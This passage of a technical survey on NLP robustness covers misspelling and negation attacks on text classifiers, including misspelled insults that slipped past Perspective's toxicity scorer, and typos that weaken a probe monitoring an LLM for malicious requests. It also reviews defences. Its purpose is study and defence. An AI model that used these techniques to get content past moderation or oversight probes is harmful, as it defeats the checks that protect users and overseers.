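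HotFlip can also replace whole words, but doing so without changing the meaning is much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a model should change its label if "good" becomes "bad". They therefore required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, among other rules. That left successful edits for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

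A tester looking for insensitivity would want the swaps that these rules reject. The tester could still list edits that change the meaning and use the formula to pick those with the smallest estimated effect on the model's output. A person would then have to confirm that the correct label had changed.

### Both attacks on one toxicity scorer

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tried both kinds of edit on the same comments. They took nine toxic examples from Perspective's demonstration website and looked for misspellings, extra dots or extra spaces that lowered the score. They also negated the same comments. These are the toxicity scores from the website on 24 February 2017:

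| Comment (some shortened) | Original | Misspelled | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you think differently you're an idiot | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| They are liberal idiots who are uneducated | 90% | 15% | 83% |
| idiots. backward thinking people. nationalists. | 80% | 17% | 74% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 91% | 11% | 84% |
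| It's stupid and wrong | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| If they voted for Hilary they are idiots | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| Screw you trump supporters | 79% | 17% | 68% |

Misspelling lowered the average score from 85% to 14%, while negation lowered it only to 76%. A moderator who flagged everything above 50% would have let all nine misspelled insults through and flagged all nine negated comments.

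This was a small demonstration on an early version of the service. The researchers kept trying misspellings until one worked, so the low scores are the best of several attempts. They also found that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words. A misspelling that worked in one comment usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of disguised insults.

Nobody checked the labels of the negated comments. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" is ambiguous, and a reader may still find it rude. "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" is clearer, and its score of 65% is hard to defend. The later test that reported a 99.7% failure rate on negated comments also lacked human labels.

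Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, ran a broader comparison using untargeted edits. Inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating letters in film reviews lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.0% to between 75.1% and 79.3%. Adding or removing a negation lowered it only to 83.9%.

Negation appears to do less damage here, but the comparison is not quite fair. Moradi and Samwald tested negation on only 200 samples and say that such samples need checking against their original labels. If many of the 200 kept their labels, a model could ignore the negation and still classify those samples correctly.

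### One sentence through both attacks

In the comment about people who think differently, the two attacks can start from the same word and then proceed differently. An attacker could use leave-one-out scoring to find that "idiot" contributes most to the classifier's score.

In a character-level attack, the attacker respells "idiot" until the score drops enough to let the insult through. "Idiiot" lowers the score from 84% to 20%, though any reader can still see the insult. An attacker testing whether the classifier ignores negation instead puts "not" before "an idiot". The score falls only to 73%, although the sentence now denies the insult.

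A spelling corrector would turn "idiiot" back into "idiot" and restore the score to 84%. It would leave "not an idiot" unchanged, because every word is already spelled correctly, so the score would stay at 73%. More generally, the two kinds of attack compare as follows:

| | Character-level attack | Insensitivity attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker edits | A few letters or symbols | Words such as "not", or the order of words or sentences |
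| True label | Stays the same | Changes |
| Model's error | Changes its prediction | Keeps its prediction |
| Use of attribution | Finding influential words to disguise | Finding words the model wrongly ignores |
| What a person must check | Whether the text is still readable and keeps its label | What the new label is |
| Suitable defence | Correcting the spelling, or training on misspelled text with the old labels | Training on edited text with new labels |

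In a negation attack like this one, attribution can instead show which strong word to negate.

The training defences in the table differ in how the edited text must be labelled. A developer can misspell thousands of comments automatically and keep their old labels, which teaches the model that misspellings should make no difference. Keeping the old labels after adding negations would teach the model to ignore "not", so those comments need new labels.

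Hosseini and colleagues also suggest temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly exceed the toxicity threshold. This would slow someone trying one misspelling after another, but it could block someone who wrote several harmless denials.

### Recognising misspelled words

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a separate word-recognition model in front of the classifier, which was a more effective defence than an ordinary spelling corrector. The model receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are the same input. It then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word.

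For words outside the recogniser's vocabulary, Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the word on unchanged, using a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing the word with a neutral one such as "a". They then attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews by trying every permitted one-letter edit until the prediction changed. For two-letter attacks, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second.

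| Defence | Accuracy without attack | One-letter attack | Two-letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with larger backup vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Training on successful attacks hardly helped because the classifier did not learn to handle misspellings of new words. The recogniser worked much better, but it lowered accuracy on normal text by 2 points when it used the neutral word. In a check of 50 successful attacks, 48 reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews, so most of the attacks caused real classification errors.

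The neutral word gave slightly better protection than the larger vocabulary, even though it led to more mistakes in recognising words (10.6% against 6.9%). Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of misspellings tried

If 100 misspellings of a word produce 11 different outputs from the recogniser, the sensitivity is 11%, and the attacker has only 11 inputs to try on the classifier instead of 100. With BERT as the classifier, average sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 14.7% with the larger vocabulary and 11.3% with the neutral word. Sensitivity describes the recogniser, so a low value does not mean that the classifier's predictions are insensitive to meaning.

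This approach cannot help when the classifier ignores a negation. Even if the recogniser correctly identifies "not", the classifier receives the same sentence it would have misread without the defence. The attack did not alter common function words or words of fewer than four letters, so the results don't show how well the system handles misspelled negations.

The recogniser can itself make the classifier insensitive to a change in meaning, because it discards some differences between spellings. "Causal" and "casual" have the same first letter, last letter and letters in between, so it can't distinguish "The link is causal" from "The link is casual". If it outputs a known word or the neutral one, the classifier receives the same text for both sentences and must give them the same label. Such pairs are rare.

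### When robustness to small edits causes insensitivity

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this conflict is general. A common defence against small edits is to train the model to give the same prediction for every input within a distance ε of the original. Let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that changes the true label, and suppose some larger edit leaves the label unchanged.

- If ε is smaller than ε*, the defence does not cover that larger edit, and it may still fool the model.
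- If ε is larger than ε*, the defence covers an input whose true label has changed, and a model that keeps its prediction there is wrong.

In text, a small edit can also change the meaning while a larger one preserves it. Changing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good", which reverses the meaning. "The flim is not godo" differs from the original in four letters but means the same. A classifier that labeled the original correctly and kept its prediction after every one-letter change would get "now good" wrong, and it might still fail on "flim" and "godo".

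Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. One model had a proven accuracy of at least 87% when no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labellers only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied.

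In one test, people judged that automatic alterations had changed the correct labels of a set of images. An undefended network gave the new label for 51% of these images, and five defended models gave it for 8% to 27%. Training a model to withstand larger changes made it more insensitive, and even training against quite small changes did some harm.

An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because it contains few images close to the boundary between two digits. A model can therefore rely on a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but doesn't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in this dataset.

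For text, Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They used a training method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms so that the model learns to keep its prediction. These are the success rates of attacks before and after the training:

| Model and task | Synonym attack, before | Synonym attack, after | Antonym attack, before | Antonym attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
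| BERT, inference | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| BERT, duplicate questions | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

The models became much less likely to change a prediction when a word was replaced with a synonym, but more likely to keep it when a word was replaced with an antonym. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than 2 points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed both effects. The antonym problem may have worsened because the training used words with similar vectors as "synonyms", and opposites often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

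The trade-off did not appear in every case. A2T, an ordinary form of adversarial training, reduced the synonym attacks' success, and for BERT it also lowered the antonym attack's success on duplicate questions from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on inference.

All these tests used word substitutions, so they don't show that protecting a classifier from typos makes it ignore "not". Typo defences may avoid the problem by limiting which edits they cover. HotFlip rejects letter changes that produce a known word, and Pruthi and colleagues don't alter short words. Either rule excludes changing "not" to "now", so training on such attacks doesn't teach a classifier to treat the two words alike.

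### Typos and current models

Recent language models are fairly robust to ordinary typos in some classification tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors, for example by replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. They tested 18 open-weight models on tasks in up to 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on natural language inference hardly changed.

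Scores fell more on other tasks. With the same number of typos, Qwen's score on multiple-choice questions about a passage fell from just over 50 to about 45. With seven typos for every ten words, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 40% to about 27%, although the program that added the typos left numbers unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that typos also lowered larger models' scores.

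The models did better on realistic typos than on random letter changes, perhaps because their training data contained many real typing errors. An attacker who picks the most damaging error for each text should do more harm than either kind of error.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested how well 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters chose the right label for requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typos. That result comes from one random set of typos, so another set might favour a different model.

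Typos can also affect a monitoring system more than the model it monitors. Some developers use probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values, to detect malicious requests. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained one on Llama 3.1 8B. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, it detected 97.4% of malicious ones, but only 85.4% when messages contained an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors.

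The language models usually interpreted the misspelled messages correctly. In a separate test of three models, which included much heavier typos, another language model rated their interpretation of the request as unchanged in 94.6% of cases. The probe was therefore oversensitive to changes that barely affected the model's interpretation.

Typos hurt the probe largely because it read the model's internal values at only one position, and a typo can sharply change the values at and just after the misspelled word. These changes were large even when the typo did not alter the number of tokens, so splitting words into more tokens is not the only way typos disturb a model. Probes that combined values from the whole message lost at most half a point to the same typos. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the values there reduced the single-position probe's loss from 12 points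 to 0.6, without correcting any spelling.

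## Can a classifier be trained to heed what it ignored?

Of the repairs described so far, training on shuffled text taught models to recognise scrambled word order, a correction rule reversed the toxicity scores of negated insults, and a perplexity detector flagged shuffled essays. None of these taught a model to change its answer when a fluent edit changes the meaning. Training on the PAWS pairs did, but people had to label every pair. For models that answer questions about a paragraph, Welbl and colleagues found a way to get such edits with less labelling.

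### Searching for a question that keeps the old answer

They attacked BERT Large after training it on SQuAD2.0, a dataset with more than 43,000 questions that their accompanying paragraphs don't answer. A model trained on it can respond "no answer", which makes altered questions much easier to label. For example, if "Tuvalu" replaces "the United States" in "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?", the paragraph almost certainly doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "no answer" and nobody has to work out a new answer.

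The attack uses no attributions. It swaps a name for another of the same type, such as one country for another, or a word for another of the same part of speech. If ŷ is the model's answer to the original question x, an edited question x' counts as a success when

P(ŷ | x') > P(ŷ | x)

The model must therefore give its old answer a higher probability than before. This is stricter than requiring the same answer, because it leaves out cases where the model keeps its answer with slightly less confidence. The search works as follows:

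1. Collect names and words from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training data. This gives an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.
2. Try up to 256 randomly chosen replacements in the question and record the probability of the old answer each time.
3. Keep the five most promising versions and make another replacement in each.
4. Stop at the first success, or after six rounds.

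This method of keeping only the best few candidates is called beam search. At the largest budget, it runs the model at most 7,680 times (5 × 6 × 256) per question. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works with black-box access that provides them.

In one case, when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. The search found a question that the paragraph couldn't answer, and the model still answered "San Mateo", with 99% confidence. Name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of the test questions and word swaps on up to 95%, excluding questions to which the model had responded "no answer".

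### How many of the attacks are real?

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each kind and sorted them:

| Edited question | Name swaps | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs a different answer or has none | 84% | 51% |
| Still has the same answer | 5% | 15% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |

Multiplying each success rate by its validity rate gives about 46% for name swaps (0.547 × 0.84) and 48% for word swaps (0.95 × 0.51). Word swaps lose their large advantage because nearly half of their successes were not valid attacks. The corrected rates may slightly underestimate how many questions are vulnerable, because the search stopped at its first success and a question with an invalid attack may also have had a valid one.

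Vulnerable questions had started with lower confidence, averaging 72.9% compared with 83.8% for the rest. This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that models repeat an answer under negation more often when they are confident in it. The success condition may explain part of the difference, since an answer that starts at 99% confidence has little room to rise.

A RoBERTa model trained on the same data, with no special defence, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of those, which suggests that some questions are easy to attack whatever the model. But only 17.5% of the edited questions found for RoBERTa also worked on BERT, so each model needs its own search.

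### Training on the swapped questions

Welbl and colleagues then added name-swapped questions to the training data with the label "no answer":

total loss = loss on ordinary questions + 0.25 × loss on swapped questions

They compared two ways of choosing the swaps. Data augmentation picks them at random. Adversarial training runs a small search, with 32 candidates and one round, for swaps that fool the model at that point in its training. The error rates below are the shares of questions with at least one successful attack at the largest budget:

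| Training | Error rate, names used in training | Error rate, new names | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7% | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1% | 76.7 |

Both methods removed much of the fault, but not all of it. With data augmentation, the model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 4.7 on unanswerable ones, so the loss doesn't show in the overall F1 score. The model had become more likely to respond "no answer". That makes it harder to attack even if it is no more sensitive to names, so some of the fall from 54.7% to 18.9% may come from extra refusals. The improvement from adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because it nearly halved the error rate while lowering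 the score on answerable questions by only 0.7 points.

The human check covered only attacks on the normally trained model. Attacks that still work after a defence may more often leave the right answer unchanged, so multiplying 18.9% or 28.3% by 0.84 would not reliably correct those figures.

On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a smaller BERT model's error rate fell from 37.3% to 20.8% with data augmentation and to 29.1% with adversarial training.

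### Do the gains reach other kinds of edit?

The results for new names show that the model hadn't simply memorised a list, but those tests still used name swaps. AddSent is a better test because it changes the paragraph instead of the question. The benefit of data augmentation carried over modestly to AddSent, where BERT Large's F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3.

Welbl and colleagues also trained a BERT model on paragraphs that contained only one possible answer of the right type. When a paragraph has only one number, a model can answer a "how many" question without using the rest of the question. When the test paragraphs contained several numbers, F1 was 48.0 after ordinary training and 58.9 after training that included swapped questions. A model trained on data like the test data reached 80.5, so the swaps closed about a third of the gap.

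The inference experiments of Kaushik and colleagues give a more direct answer. Workers changed the correct label of a sentence pair by revising either the first sentence, called the premise, or the second, called the hypothesis. The researchers then trained BERT on different mixtures:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on revised premises | Accuracy on revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 39.7% | 59.5% |
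| 3,300 with revised premises | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 6,600 with either | 64.6% | 67.8% |

Training on revised hypotheses made the model somewhat better on revised premises, but training on revised premises made it worse on revised hypotheses than ordinary training did. The sets differ in size, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer can't assume that training on one kind of edit will protect against another. The model trained on the mixed set did well on both kinds.

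### Revised reviews as training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds revised versions of texts, edited so that their labels change, to the training data. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on film reviews, and adding 1,707 revised reviews raised its accuracy from 79.3% to 81.5% on original reviews and from 55.7% to 92.0% on revised ones. Doubling the data with more original reviews instead gave 80.4% and 59.6%, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

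The revisions make irrelevant words less useful for predicting the label, both for a word-counting model and for a neural network. "Horror" appears in an original negative review and again in its positive revision, so it no longer predicts the label. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training with the revisions raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% but lowered its accuracy on originals from 90.2% to 88.5%.

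Some of that gain could come from recognising the workers' style, since a BERT model could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Tests on text from other websites avoid this problem because none of that text was revised. On Amazon product reviews, training on originals and revisions together, rather than on the same number of originals alone, raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%.

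The revisions were expensive. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it, and the whole study, including the sentence pairs, cost $10,778.14. A small number of revisions also has less effect in a large dataset. When the researchers added the same 1,707 revisions to 19,000 original reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 79.5% on revised reviews, compared with 92.0% with a smaller dataset.

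A classifier trained on small edits may also learn too narrow a lesson. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits produce simplistic changes, and they generate looser rewrites by machine. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on revisions written by people.

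Developers can now ask a language model for the edits. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does this to help train a small model from a larger one, prompting for the smallest change that flips a restaurant review's sentiment. But *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that language models sometimes return the text unchanged and often just insert a negation, which frequently leaves the label ambiguous or the same. A developer who trusted the requested labels would train the classifier on these errors, so someone still has to check at least a sample.

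### Contrast sets for testing

Label-changing edits are also useful in a test set. Gardner and colleagues propose that the experts who build a dataset edit some of its test examples by hand, usually in ways that change the label. They call the edited versions of one example a contrast set. Most edits took one to three minutes, so one person could produce about 1,000 in a week.

On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the ordinary test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. It got both versions of a review right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on the two sets, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder to read. The experts wrote the edits without looking for ones that fooled a model, so the drop doesn't come from picking the most damaging of thousands of candidates, as it can in a search.

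Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn the habits of the experts who write the edits. They also warn that a good score can't prove the fault is absent, since the experts write only a few of the possible edits.

### Proving something about every deletion

Formal verification can cover all the edits of one kind. A different team, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, used it on natural language inference. In one of their examples, deleting words from a premise about a little boy in a blue shirt raised a model's confidence in its answer from 86.4% to 91.9%. They wanted to prove that this could not happen, whichever words someone deleted:

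P(ŷ | x') ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x' made by deleting words from the premise

A 14-word premise has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of words, and the number doubles with each extra word. Interval bound propagation avoids testing them one by one:

1. For the values inside the network that a deletion can affect, compute a range wide enough to cover every possible deletion.
2. Pass the ranges through the remaining layers, computing the lowest and highest value that each layer could produce.
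3. At the end, read off the highest possible probability of the original answer.
4. If it is no higher than the probability for the full text, the property holds for that text.

If the full text scores 0.80 and the upper limit is 0.78, the proof succeeds. A limit of 0.90 would be inconclusive, because the ranges may include combinations of values that no deletion produces.

Checking 300 sentence pairs took 3 seconds. A beam search took 505 seconds, and a search of up to 200,000 deletions per pair took 45,674 seconds, or nearly 13 hours. With ordinary training, the model gave a correct answer with a successful proof on only 2.83% of test pairs. Adding the upper limit to the training objective raised this to 18.36%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 77.22% to 75.51%. On a second dataset, ordinary accuracy fell much further, from 60.00% to 44.95%.

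The proof guarantees that the classifier does not become more confident when premise words are deleted, but not that it uses the premise. A classifier that ignored the premise would satisfy the condition on every pair, because deleting premise words would never change its probabilities. The experiments also used a small attention model from 2016, and Welbl, Huang and colleagues expect the ranges to become looser in a deeper network such as BERT.

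*Text-CRS* (2023) certifies nearly the opposite property, that a prediction stays the same when an attacker deletes up to a certain number of words. *AdaptDel* (2025) continues this work on random deletion. Such a guarantee is useful against oversensitivity attacks, but it can certify a wrong answer if it covers deleting a "not" that decides the label. The proof about handwritten digits has the same weakness.

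### Training language models to respond to "not"

Recent work on language models is mostly about answering questions, not assigning labels. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models have trouble with a changed premise because their training data mostly contain the factual version of a question and rarely include what should follow from the altered one.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to change its answer when a question contains a negation. Since a negation usually pushes a model away from its old answer but not far enough, their method, ALiT, exaggerates that push:

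target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

The method multiplies the change that negation makes to the model's logits by β, using the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another answer ahead by a required margin. The margin is larger when the model was more confident originally. For example, suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and adding "not" changes them to 8 and 7. Doubling those changes (β = 2) gives 6 and 8, so "Paris" wins by 2. The researchers train the model to reproduce the resulting target on negated questions and penalise it for changing its responses to ordinary ones.

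They trained on one collection of questions and tested on five others, comparing ALiT with three standard methods:

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training, which penalises the old answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
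| DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

A model can change many of its answers and still be badly repaired. After unlikelihood training or DPO, more than 40% of the new answers were of the wrong type, such as something other than a city when the question called for one. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. Fine-tuning taught the model to fall back on a few stock answers. When the original answer was the usual fallback, fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

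ALiT raised that share to 40.2%, so it still failed on most of these questions. The same breakdown gives it 67.1% on the remaining questions. This is hard to reconcile with its 85.0% average, so the breakdown is less certain than the main result.

A sentiment classifier can't give an answer of the wrong type, but it could learn a stock response, such as labelling every text that contains "not" as negative. The other five collections contained new questions with the same four forms of negation, so they don't test unfamiliar kinds of edit. Yoon and colleagues also don't report a test on phrases like "not only", which don't change the right answer.

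Testers can look for such faults by prompting, without training. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a language model label a review and then asks it for the smallest edit that would reverse that label. In the example prompt, the model turns a film that is "dull, predictable" and unengaging into one that is "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit replaces every criticism, so it doesn't show which one decided the label, but a tester could classify the new text and then undo the changes one at a time.

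### Search or attribution?

Both methods help a tester find edits that a model ignores, but they produce different evidence:

| | Beam search over swaps | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per text | Up to 7,680 runs at the largest budget | One run per word plus one for leave-one-out, or usually 20 to 300 gradient computations for Integrated Gradients |
| Access | Output probabilities | Output probabilities for leave-one-out, parameters and gradients for Integrated Gradients |
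| Result | An edited text with the old answer | A score for each word |
| Human check | Whether the right answer changed | The same, once the tester has written an edit |
| Explanation | Little beyond the example | A possible reason, which may be wrong |

Search has the advantage that each valid success is an error by the model, whereas an attribution score only suggests where to look. But the search result doesn't explain the error. If a model gives the same date for Tuvalu as for the United States, it may be relying on "Bretton Woods", on "when", or on the only date in the paragraph. Attributions can help separate these explanations, and averaging them over many questions can reveal patterns such as the image model's reliance on "many".

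A search of 7,680 attempts also shows only that a damaging edit exists, not how often an ordinary edit would do damage. Testers can measure that by trying one random swap per question, which would serve the same purpose as the control prefixes in the 2018 experiments.

The methods can be combined. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, used leave-one-out scoring to find the five most important words in a paragraph, then had a program paraphrase the text without them. This lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55 on 1,000 questions, whereas untargeted paraphrasing had caused no large increase in errors. Their edits were meant to preserve the meaning, so the attack exposes oversensitivity. To test for insensitivity, a tester could search for replacements only for the lowest-scoring name. In a question with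 three names, that would cut the candidates in the first round by about two thirds, but it would miss any failure caused by replacing either of the other two.
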